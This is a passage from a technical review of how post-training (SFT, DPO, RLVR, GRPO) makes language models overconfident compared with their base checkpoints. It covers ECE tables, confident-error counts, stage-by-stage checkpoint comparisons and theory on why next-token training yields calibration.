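The direction and rough size of the gap hold in both sets of figures. Every chat checkpoint makes at least ten times as many confident errors as its base, every chat ECE is about 0.2 or higher, and every base ECE is below 0.1. The exact multiples and the ranking of the families are unreliable, as are the exact factors of 4 to 14 from the plain-prompt test, which rest entirely on the doubtful counts. The chat weights are still probably overconfident without their template, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same with option letters in all six of their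 pairs.

### Repeated answers and obscure subjects

Huang and colleagues tested whether confident errors were accidents of greedy generation, with a better answer nearly as likely. They drew ten new answers at a temperature of 0.7 to questions that the chat checkpoints had got confidently wrong. In a sample of 1,000 such errors from two chat checkpoints, the same wrong answer persisted in 68% of cases for Mistral 7B and 72% for Qwen3 8B. Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced these rates to 44% and 50%.

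The persistence is not very surprising, because a geometric mean of 0.95 over four tokens gives the whole answer a probability of at least 0.81, so a model will repeat most such answers whether they are right or wrong. The rarity of the right answer is more informative. It appeared in 7% of cases for Mistral and 6% for Qwen3 at a temperature of 0.7, and in 12% and 11% at 1.0. The added variety at the higher temperature came mostly from other wrong answers.

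Agreement between samples is therefore a poor way to find these errors. On 500 right and 500 wrong answers above the cut-off, agreement separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for Qwen3 8B, barely above chance. The averaged token probability did better, at 0.66 and 0.72, so an answer with a confidence of 0.99 was still more likely to be right than one with 0.96. However, rejecting the least confident fifth of the answers above the cut-off only raised the accuracy of the rest from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3.

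In PopQA, confident errors were most frequent on fairly obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages receive between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Base checkpoints assigned low probabilities to their answers about these subjects, while chat checkpoints often assigned probabilities above 0.95.

Huang and colleagues also checked where the first token of the right answer ranked among the model's candidates when a chat checkpoint was confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, which asks about better-known things, the median rank was 6 for Mistral 7B and 5 for Qwen3 8B. On PopQA, it was 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen. So on familiar subjects, the model often had the right answer among its top few candidates but put too much probability on a wrong one. On obscure subjects, it mostly lacked the knowledge to answer, and its confidence no longer reflected that.

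Qwen3 14B was more accurate than Qwen3 8B but made more confident errors in the main comparison (2,061 against 1,768), mainly because it gave more answers above the cut-off. The share of those answers that were wrong fell only slightly, from 26% to 23%.

### Three pairs in *BaseCal*

*BaseCal* tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with a set-up that differs from that of Huang and colleagues in nearly every respect. The prompts contained five solved examples, the confidence was the plain average, and Qwen2.5 14B judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. The researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and disagreed with one. Such a judge accepts a correct answer in unexpected wording, which a list of names may miss.

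On TriviaQA, the chat checkpoint was overconfident and worse calibrated than its base in all three families. The OLMo 2 chat checkpoint, taken after RLVR, the last stage of post-training, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.212. *BaseCal* compares base and chat checkpoints in reliability diagrams but tabulates ECE only for the chat checkpoints' answers, so the direction of the calibration gap is clearer than its size.

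The chat checkpoints also answered questions from four other datasets. Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google's search engine, and WebQuestions has questions whose answers come from a database of facts. SQuAD contains questions that people wrote about particular Wikipedia paragraphs. The last dataset is MMLU, with its option letters. These are the ECE figures for the chat checkpoints:

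| Chat checkpoint | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.383 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.556 | 0.449 | 0.601 | 0.257 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.440 | 0.364 | 0.446 | 0.247 |

ECE varies more across datasets than across model families. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE ranges from 0.107 on MMLU to 0.526 on SQuAD, while the three families differ by at most 0.17 on any one dataset. Testing only on MMLU would therefore make the Llama checkpoint look just mildly overconfident.

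SQuAD is an extreme case because the team's prompt included the question but not the paragraph it was about. The models had to answer from memory, and many of the questions are hard or even meaningless without the paragraph. Accuracy must have been low, since an ECE of 0.601 from overconfidence means Qwen2.5 got at most 40% of the answers right. Its average token probability stayed high anyway, because the tokens after the first are easy to predict once the model has started an answer, right or wrong.

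Qwen2.5 had the highest ECE on all five datasets. Llama 3.1 had the lowest on TriviaQA and MMLU, and OLMo 2 had the lowest on the other three. The Qwen chat checkpoint was also worse calibrated than the Llama one in the main comparison by Huang and colleagues and in the MMLU tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, which used Qwen3. Only the appendix figures of Huang and colleagues show Llama as worse calibrated than Qwen.

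Larger Qwen2.5 chat checkpoints were better calibrated on TriviaQA. The ECE was 0.341 at 7 billion parameters, 0.269 at 14 billion, 0.266 at 32 billion and 0.209 at 72 billion. The Brier score fell at every step, from 0.312 to 0.208. The 72-billion-parameter model still had about the same ECE as the OLMo 2 chat checkpoint, which is a tenth of its size.

The same checkpoint can get quite different figures across studies. On TriviaQA, the Llama 3.1 8B chat checkpoint has an ECE of 0.173 in *BaseCal* and 0.338 in the appendix of Huang and colleagues. More lenient grading, the five examples in the prompt and the doubts about the appendix are likelier reasons for the gap than the method of averaging. Averaging can't explain it, because the plain average gives higher confidence than the geometric mean and should make an overconfident model look worse. On MMLU, the same checkpoint scored 0.107 here,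 0.038 in *Mind the Gap* and 0.167 in the 2026 test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

Of these five datasets, only TriviaQA has a direct comparison between base and chat checkpoints. For Natural Questions, WebQuestions, SQuAD and MMLU, *BaseCal* has no results for base checkpoints answering the questions themselves, so the table shows how poorly calibrated the chat checkpoints are but not how much of this post-training caused. The base checkpoints may also be badly calibrated on SQuAD. When they scored the chat checkpoints' answers, the ECE was still 0.21 to 0.32, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 on TriviaQA. On hard questions, the questions themselves and the averaged score may contribute as much to a large ECE as post-training does.

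## OLMo 2, Zephyr and Llama 3.1 models after each stage of training

Testing versions saved between the base and chat checkpoints can show where calibration got worse. Researchers have done this for OLMo 2 7B, Zephyr (built from Mistral 7B), AlpacaFarm (built from the first Llama 7B) and Tülu 3 (built from Llama 3.1 8B). Preference training raised confidence in all of them. SFT seems to have caused most of the worsening in calibration in OLMo 2 but almost none in Zephyr.

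### OLMo 2 on TriviaQA

*BaseCal* gives the ECE of OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, for several confidence scores.

| Confidence score | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated probability | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| Token probability after mapping back to the base | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

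The base checkpoint's ECE appears only in a plot, but SFT probably added more to the first row than the 0.049 that DPO and RLVR added together. SFT would have added less only if the base's ECE was above 0.114, which is unlikely because the base had an ECE of only 0.027 when it scored the chat checkpoint's answers. If it did about as well on its own answers, SFT accounts for roughly three quarters of the final gap. The test set has 11,313 questions, so chance would move each figure in the first row by only about 0.005, and the small change from RLVR is probably real.

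Stated probabilities became better calibrated over the same stages. The SFT checkpoint has the best-calibrated token probabilities of the three and the worst-calibrated stated ones. *BaseCal* attributes the improvement to instruction following, because the prompt requires a bare number between 0 and 1, which the earlier checkpoints may be worse at giving. By the last stage the stated probabilities have a slightly lower ECE than the token probabilities but a worse Brier score (0.272 against 0.247), so they probably separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

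Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning. When most samples agree, entropy is low, which counts as high confidence. Semantic entropy also improved with each stage, but like the entropy scores of Moore and colleagues, it isn't a probability of being right, so its ECE is hard to interpret.

For the last row, *BaseCal* trained a single linear map from the chat checkpoint's final internal state to the base checkpoint's state on the same text, using 10,000 questions and no answer key. The base's output layer then turned the mapped state into token probabilities. This improved calibration after every stage of training, so no stage seems to have erased the information needed for calibrated confidence.

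### Mistral 7B to Zephyr

Zephyr's developers trained Mistral 7B with SFT on UltraChat, about 200,000 machine-written conversations, and then with DPO. He et al. tested the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints on MMLU's validation questions, with no solved examples and an open bracket at the end of the prompt. Average confidence didn't change after SFT but rose sharply after DPO. The SFT checkpoint was the only tuned model in their study that kept its base model's calibration.

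*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found the same order on open questions, using two other releases from the Zephyr series. It measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that agreed in meaning, so answer length doesn't affect the score. The DPO checkpoint was badly calibrated, while the SFT checkpoint's calibration stayed much closer to the base model's, as the paper's theory about training losses predicts.

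In the third test of this lineage, Huang and colleagues counted confident errors on their PopQA and TriviaQA questions, again with a cut-off of 0.95. The base model made 186 such errors, the SFT checkpoint 13 and the DPO checkpoint 655. Taken literally, SFT nearly eliminated confident errors and DPO then multiplied them by 50, but length matters a great deal in this test.

The SFT checkpoint's count of 13 confident errors is an artefact of answer length. The base model's answers had about 3 tokens and the SFT checkpoint's had 10 to 12, usually a whole sentence. Words like "the" and "official" often have probabilities of 0.70 to 0.85 because other phrasings would also work. A ten-token sentence with a three-token name at 0.97 per token and seven such words at 0.80 has a geometric mean of 0.85, so it misses the cut-off despite the name's high probability. With the cut-off lowered to 0.80, the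 SFT checkpoint made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341. This 10% rise fits the other two tests far better than a 93% fall.

Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first token, which they treat as unaffected by length. It averaged 3.15 for the base model, 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO, equivalent to an even choice among about 23, 7 and 2 tokens. The drop after SFT doesn't show that the model became surer of its answers, because a model that opens most replies with "The" has low first-token entropy however unsure it is of the name that follows. The ratio between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens didn't rise after SFT. It was typically about 4.9 for the base model, 4.3 after SFT and 47 after DPO.

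### Why DPO can sharpen answers so much

DPO compares how far training has raised the log probability of the preferred response with how far it has raised that of the rejected one. Call the difference $\Delta$. The loss on one pair is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta) = \ln\bigl(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the starting model restrains the change. The loss falls from 0.69 at $\beta\Delta = 0$ to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, and never stops falling. Huang and colleagues conclude that DPO pushes the margin between responses towards infinity, even on facts the model doesn't know.

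That holds only if the preference data contain no contradictions. If people choose answer A over answer B in 70% of comparisons, the loss has its minimum where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7$, so $\beta\Delta$ is finite, at 0.85. The model's log odds change by $\Delta$, which is $0.85/\beta$. A model that starts with 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B therefore ends at 0.84 on A if $\beta$ is 1, and above 0.999 if $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting. A small $\beta$ is enough to produce overconfidence, even with a finite margin, if training runs close to the minimum.

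Huang and colleagues also ran more DPO on Mistral's own chat checkpoint, for ten epochs on 3,000 preference pairs. ECE on the factual questions rose at every measurement, from 0.282 after the first epoch to 0.410 after the tenth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Ten epochs on so few pairs is harsher than ordinary training, and the loss of accuracy suggests overfitting. Qwen3 8B is a counterexample, since DPO didn't widen its first-token margins in the same way.

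### AlpacaFarm and the two sets of Llama 3.1 checkpoints

AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for training on preferences, includes Llama 7B checkpoints trained with SFT and then PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. He et al. tested these checkpoints on MMLU in the same way as Zephyr's, and confidence rose at both stages. This counts against the null result of Zhu et al., who found no significant further rise in ECE after PPO on the same base model. Their use of LoRA in the PPO stage remains a likely reason for that null result.

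For Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues used the Tülu 3 checkpoints by Lambert and colleagues, not Meta's chat release. They don't report expected calibration error (ECE) for each training stage, but their counts show how reliable a confidence of 0.95 was.

| Checkpoint | Answers at 0.95 or more (% of questions) | Wrong answers among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 6.8 | 63 | 4% |
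| After SFT | 14.4 | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 24.1 | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 28.5 | 852 | 13% |

A calibrated model would get at most 5% of the answers above the 0.95 confidence cut-off wrong, and only the base model stays within that limit. SFT multiplied the number of these confident errors by 4.1, DPO by a further 2.4 and RLVR by a further 1.4. DPO added the most errors, 363, compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR.

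Answer length is a much smaller problem here than with Zephyr. Huang and colleagues describe the length as constant across the four checkpoints, but it rose from about 2.5 tokens in the base model to a little over 3 after SFT. If all the uncertainty is in the first token, that token needs a probability of 0.88 for a 2.6-token answer to reach the cut-off and 0.84 for a 3.3-token answer. Such a small drop in the required probability could hardly quadruple the errors.

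The base model's count of confident errors is less certain, because the same checkpoint makes 38 in the paper's main comparison and 23 in its breakdown by dataset. However, it gives about as many correct answers above the cut-off here as in the main comparison, and confident errors rise after SFT by far more than the three base counts differ.

In the main comparison, 11% of the answers from Meta's own chat checkpoint that were above the cut-off were wrong. Two developers using different data and training recipes therefore worsened the calibration of the same base model by broadly similar amounts.

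Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with versions trained with SFT, DPO or GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. In their reliability diagrams, the base model is well calibrated and all three tuned versions are clearly overconfident. They don't give ECE for the individual versions or say who trained them, or whether the DPO and GRPO versions started from the SFT one. The diagrams therefore support the claim that SFT can make this base model overconfident on MMLU, but they can't show how much DPO or GRPO added.

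| Lineage | Test | Base | After SFT | After preference training | After RLVR or GRPO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | TriviaQA, ECE of average token probability | Lower (plot only) | 0.163 | 0.196 (DPO) | 0.212 (RLVR) | *BaseCal* |
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | MMLU, option letters | Calibrated | About the same | Confidence rises sharply (DPO) | None | He and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | Open questions, repeated sampling | Calibrated | Close to base | Badly calibrated (DPO) | None | *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* |
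| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | PopQA and TriviaQA, confident errors | 186 | 13 (long answers) | 655 (DPO) | None | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama 7B to AlpacaFarm | MMLU, option letters | Least confident | More confident | More confident again (PPO) | None | He and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 | PopQA and TriviaQA, confident errors | 63 | 258 | 621 (DPO) | 852 (RLVR) | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unnamed versions | MMLU, reliability diagrams | Calibrated | Overconfident | Overconfident (DPO) | Overconfident (GRPO) | Luo and colleagues |

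### Why OLMo 2 and Zephyr disagree about SFT

The two lineages differ in their base models, SFT data, test questions, prompts and confidence scores. Some of these differences are poor explanations.

The type of question doesn't seem to explain why SFT affected the calibration of Zephyr and Llama 3.1 differently. Zephyr's calibration stayed close to its base model's after SFT, both on MMLU answer letters and on open questions. Llama 3.1 became overconfident after SFT on both types of question, although the two tests may have used different checkpoints. Its overconfidence is visible in the MMLU diagrams, so multiple choice doesn't simply hide the harm of SFT.

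Prompts also affect measured calibration. Zephyr's result held with no solved examples on MMLU and with five on open questions. Luo and colleagues tried four wordings of the same instruction on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat checkpoint, and its ECE on MMLU ranged from 0.102 to 0.133. That spread of about 0.03 is far smaller than the probable change from SFT, but as large as the change from DPO in OLMo 2. When prompts differ, a small difference between stages may therefore come from the prompts rather than the training.

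The confidence score is harder to rule out as an explanation. The SFT results for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 on open questions use averaged token probabilities, which depend on wording as well as on the answer. A base checkpoint might split its probability between "Paris", "paris" and "It's Paris". SFT teaches it to settle on one form, which raises the averaged score even if the model is no surer that the answer is Paris. He and colleagues would call this a change in format uncertainty, and it would not show up in repeated sampling with answers grouped by meaning. It could account for part of the OLMo 2 step.

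*BaseCal* comes close to testing this, because semantic entropy also groups answers by meaning. Semantic entropy had a poor ECE of 0.258 after SFT, but *BaseCal* gives no base-model figure for comparison and sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which exaggerates agreement between samples. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at that temperature produces the likelier one 84% of the time. The Llama 3.1 diagrams on MMLU are better evidence that SFT can damage more than wording, since a letter has few alternative phrasings.

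He et al. also ran their bracket-and-letter experiment on Llama 7B, in a version with DPO as well as SFT. The training task was to pick a named English word out of four options, which the base model did correctly 70% of the time. In the DPO runs, the two answers in each preference pair differed in format ("(A)" preferred to "It's (A)"), in the chosen letter, or in both.

Like SFT, DPO caused overconfidence on MMLU only when it trained the answer letters, and DPO on the letters alone did the most harm. Of the six schemes, only DPO on format both taught the task, raising accuracy to 96%, and left MMLU calibration intact. Calibration therefore depends on which tokens the training targets as well as on the method, and DPO does more harm than SFT when both target the answer.

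The SFT data is therefore the most plausible reason for the disagreement. UltraChat consists of long conversations, in which short factual answers make up a small part of the training text. The Tülu 3 mixture has about 940,000 examples, nearly five times as many, and if more of them are short questions with short answers, SFT on it would make the model more confident on exactly the tokens that these tests score. The number of examples can't be the only factor, since AlpacaFarm's SFT checkpoint was trained on about 10,000, judging by its name, and still became more confident. Zhu and colleagues also found that Alpaca harmed Llama 7B's calibration more than OpenAssistant did.

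The base model could also explain the difference. SFT did little harm in every test that started from Mistral 7B and more harm in every test that started from Llama or OLMo. Mistral's calibration may hold up better under SFT, or its developers may have trained it on something that Llama and OLMo lacked. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to run SFT on UltraChat and on the Tülu 3 mixture from the same base, then score both results by averaged token probability and by repeated sampling. Nobody has reported such a test for these lineages.

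## Base and chat models scored by repeated sampling

Unlike averaged token probabilities, agreement between sampled answers doesn't depend on wording, as long as the answers are grouped by meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, November 2025; ICLR 2026) scored nearly 30 base checkpoints and more than 30 chat checkpoints this way. It also presents a theory of why base models should be calibrated.

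### Fifty answers to each question

For each question, Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The largest group of answers with the same meaning counts as the model's answer, and its share of the 50 is the confidence. An invented example for the capital of Australia:

| Answer as written | Times | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 19 | Canberra |
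| It's Canberra. | 9 | Canberra |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 5 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 14 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 3 | Melbourne |

The confidence is 33/50, or 0.66. Without grouping, it would be 19/50, or 0.38, because the model phrased the same answer in three ways.

Fifty samples give a slightly noisy estimate. Picking the largest group also pushes the score up when answers are nearly tied. If a model is split evenly between two answers, the largest share will be about 0.56 on average, not 0.50. This makes base and chat checkpoints alike look a little overconfident.

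The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school maths word problems), OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level maths problems), SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models) and TriviaQA (easier factual questions). The team used up to 10,000 questions from each. For maths, they compared the final numbers or formulas. For the factual questions, the chat version of Qwen3 14B judged whether two answers meant the same, so "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" fell into one group.

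Each prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles: a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning before the answer (maths only). The chat checkpoints received the examples in their own templates, with an instruction about the format. In total, there were more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper's text has "Gemini" in place of Gemma, but its model list includes Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and no Gemini models. A few chat checkpoints, such as Qwen3 32B, have no public base checkpoint, so the pooled results do not strictly compare matched pairs.

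### SmoothECE

Ordinary ECE can jump when confidence barely changes. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.499 and gets them all right, and gives the other half 0.501 and gets them all wrong. With a bin edge at 0.5, the ECE is about 0.50. If every answer had a confidence of 0.501, they would all fall in one bin with an accuracy of 0.5, and the ECE would be 0.001.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, replaced the bins with a smooth average. For each answer they take the outcome minus the confidence, which is positive when the model was right and negative when it was wrong. They spread this difference over nearby confidence values with a bell-shaped curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, add up the curves and measure the total distance from zero:

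$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Bigl|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, \hat p_i)\,(y_i - \hat p_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

With a width of 0.05, the two versions of the example score about 0.008 and 0.001, so the tiny change in confidence no longer matters much. The original method sets the width from the data, but Nakkiran and colleagues fixed it at 0.05 to make the result resemble an ordinary ECE with bins of that width.

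### Results by answer style

Nearly all base models, including most with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy across the base models, whereas Kadavath et al. and Zhu et al. had found larger base models better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

Some of these good scores may be easy to get. A model that has to answer a competition problem in one phrase will usually be wrong, and if its 50 answers vary widely, its confidence is low too. Confidence of 0.07 and accuracy of 0.05 give a calibration error of only 0.02. The model is still calibrated, because its uncertainty is appropriate, but TriviaQA is a more demanding test because confidence there covers a wider range.

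Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Grouping answers by meaning didn't remove the miscalibration, so the overconfidence that other studies found in free-text answers can't be only a matter of wording. The appendix has error figures for individual models. The values below are the SmoothECE of three Qwen3 pairs on OpenMathInstruct, with the base checkpoint before the arrow and the chat checkpoint after it.

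| Pair | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 → 0.941 | 0.017 → 0.490 | 0.230 → 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 → 0.947 | 0.031 → 0.507 | 0.203 → 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 → 0.951 | 0.024 → 0.504 | 0.202 → 0.154 |

The chat figures for one-phrase answers are doubtful. An error of 0.94 means the model gave nearly the same answer every time and was right at most about 6% of the time. Chat models, especially Qwen's, often reasoned at length when the prompt asked for one phrase, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded any maths reply with more than 15 characters before its first line break. The remaining replies may be fragments rather than considered answers. The figures for sentence answers are more credible because no such filter applied, and the calibration gap there is still almost 0.5. Other families had much smaller errors on the same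 problems. For Mistral 7B v0.3, all six figures for the base and chat checkpoints are 0.21 or lower.

With step-by-step reasoning, the gap reversed. The Qwen3 chat checkpoints had a lower error than their base checkpoints at all three sizes, by 0.131, 0.077 and 0.048. The direction of the error also changed. When reasoning step by step, base models were underconfident on both maths datasets, while chat models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct.

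The underconfidence follows partly from how the method counts answers. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Only 59% of its attempts reach the right answer, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, but the failed attempts go wrong in different places and end in different numbers, so the right answer is still the most common one almost every time. Over many such problems, accuracy is close to 1 and confidence is about 0.59, for a calibration error of roughly 0.4. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this in the base models on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always right but often had a small lead.

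Post-training concentrates probability on likely tokens, which should reduce the stray steps and raise agreement between attempts. That would explain why the chat models initially had less error on OpenMathInstruct and why their error was in the opposite direction. On GSM8K, a model whose most common answer is almost always right has little room to be overconfident. On harder problems, several attempts may share the same mistaken approach, so that agreement exceeds accuracy. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the finding by Cao and colleagues that base models are too uncertain over long texts and that instruction tuning often reduces this excess uncertainty.

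### Why next-token training leaves no easy correction

Pretraining does not require a model to state its confidence, so good calibration in base models needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues propose one that starts from the loss. Next-token training minimizes the log loss, which is the negative log probability the model gives to the actual text. Summed over the tokens of an answer, this loss equals the negative log probability of the whole answer.

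Suppose that on a set of questions a model has a confidence of 0.7 in its most common answer but is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down the probability of every wording of that answer, and scaling up everything else to compensate, can bring the confidence to a new value $q$. The average change in log loss is

$$-0.6\,\ln\frac{q}{0.7} - 0.4\,\ln\frac{1-q}{0.3}.$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.023 per answer lower than before. If the model had been right 70% of the time, no value of $q$ would have lowered the loss. So a simple correction can always lower the loss of a miscalibrated model but not of a calibrated one.

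*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its probabilities can lower a strictly proper loss, such as the log loss or the Brier score. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the result to groups of text answers, considering only corrections that depend on the model's confidence in its top answer, such as "whenever confidence is 0.7, reduce it to 0.6".

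They also proved a version for models that are only nearly calibrated. If no correction of this kind could lower the log loss by more than 0.0002 per answer, the calibration error is at most 0.01. The gain shrinks with the square of the error, so halving the error leaves about a quarter of the gain. Correcting a large error therefore lowers the training loss much more than correcting a small one.

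The claim that pretraining finds these corrections is still a conjecture. It assumes that a well-trained language model has already made every improvement that is easy for it to learn. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a few extra layers could carry out a simple adjustment of the probabilities, so if such an adjustment still lowered the loss, further training would probably have found it. A later theorem supports the idea for networks of slightly different sizes, but nobody has proved it for the way developers train language models.

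A proper loss isn't enough without that assumption. Błasiok and colleagues point out that even logistic regression, which minimizes the log loss, can be miscalibrated because it can't represent the necessary adjustments. The loss also has to be low on new data. The older image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found overconfident were trained for a long time on small datasets, and their accuracy kept improving after their loss on new images had begun to rise. Pretraining uses so much text that the training and held-out losses are nearly the same, and developers monitor the held-out loss. This may be why Nakkiran and colleagues found so little variation between base models.

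*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by multiplying the probability of every response whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold by a factor $s$, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. The slope of the log loss at $s = 1$ equals the difference between the total probability the model gives those responses and their true frequency. If changing $s$ can't improve the loss, the slope must be zero, so the total probability matches the true frequency. This is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it checks one threshold instead of every level of confidence.

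The argument also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A model could be calibrated on the training text as a whole and still be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on maths, as long as the errors cancelled. They argue that this is unlikely if the model can easily tell the two kinds of question apart, since it could then correct each separately.

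### Why the model must foresee its answer

A language model writes one token at a time and never produces its confidence in an answer as a number. To lower its confidence in Canberra from 0.7 to 0.6, it has to change the probability of the first token it writes, before it has settled on either a wording or an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues derived the change that each token needs:

$$p'(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

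Here $p$ is the original probability of token $z_i$ and $p'$ the corrected one. The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction, and $g_i$ is the chance that a reply beginning with the text so far, including $z_i$, will end up giving the model's top answer. Reducing a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 requires $e^{\tau} \approx 0.643$. In an invented case with three possible first tokens:

| First token | Original probability | Chance of ending in Canberra | Factor | Corrected probability |
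|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

To apply the right factor to "The", the model needs some internal estimate that three quarters of the replies beginning with that word go on to name Canberra. The estimate depends only on which replies the model is likely to produce, not on whether Canberra is correct.

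Nakkiran and colleagues proved that if a model can compute these chances easily, a small added circuit can carry out the whole correction. They didn't prove that training would find that circuit. That it would is another conjecture, though a reasonable one.

This explains why answer style matters. For a short factual question, a model can probably estimate from the question alone how often it will give each answer, however it phrases them. For a hard maths problem, it usually can't know its final answer until it has worked through the steps. The correction is then hard to learn, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. The theory also doesn't predict the direction of the error, so the underconfidence of base models that reason step by step is an additional finding.

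The same reasoning limits the theory to the top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers would require corrections that depend on the whole distribution, and there are far too many of these for a model to learn. The theory therefore doesn't predict a low score on measures that count every option, such as the static calibration error that Oh and Hwang used.

### A test without an answer key

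The theory predicts that a base model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. Researchers can check this prediction without knowing any correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

They sampled 50 replies to each question and kept only the final answer from each. They then used LoRA to train a version of the model to give the final answer immediately. When the original replies worked step by step, the adapted model had to predict the final answer without writing out the reasoning. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured the KL divergence between the adapted model's predictions and the original model's actual answers, which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

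Five model sizes and three answer styles gave 15 data points. The original model tended to have a low calibration error where the adapted model predicted the answers well. Predictions were poor and calibration errors high only in the five step-by-step runs and when the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered in sentences.

This result agrees with the theory, but most of the pattern is a contrast between replies with and without reasoning. Anything else that makes long reasoning hard to calibrate would produce the same contrast. The smallest model's sentence replies are better evidence, because they involved no written reasoning and still combined poor prediction with poor calibration. They are also an exception to the good calibration of small base models. However, one such point is weak evidence, and the probe covers only one family and one dataset.

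### Why reward and preference training carries no such guarantee

The argument depends on a loss that is lowest at the true probabilities, and a reward for correct answers doesn't have this property. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives A with probability $q$ and receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

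$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q.$$

This keeps rising until $q = 1$, whereas the log loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of RLVR in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*: its reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a confident wrong answer is penalized no more than a hesitant one. DPO's loss also doesn't tie the probabilities to how often an answer is right.

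Two experiments from early 2026 fit this account. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained the chat version of Qwen3 8B on maths problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model's average confidence rose during training, and one measure of its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on a 2024 maths competition. The competition has only 30 problems, and the model was already badly calibrated before training.

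*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared SFT with GRPO from the same base models. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while SFT gave much better calibration, even on data unlike the training set. To examine whether reinforcement learning could in principle favour replies with suitable confidence, the study also sampled many replies from the base models. The final decision had a high probability in nearly all of them, so the training had few cautious replies to reinforce.

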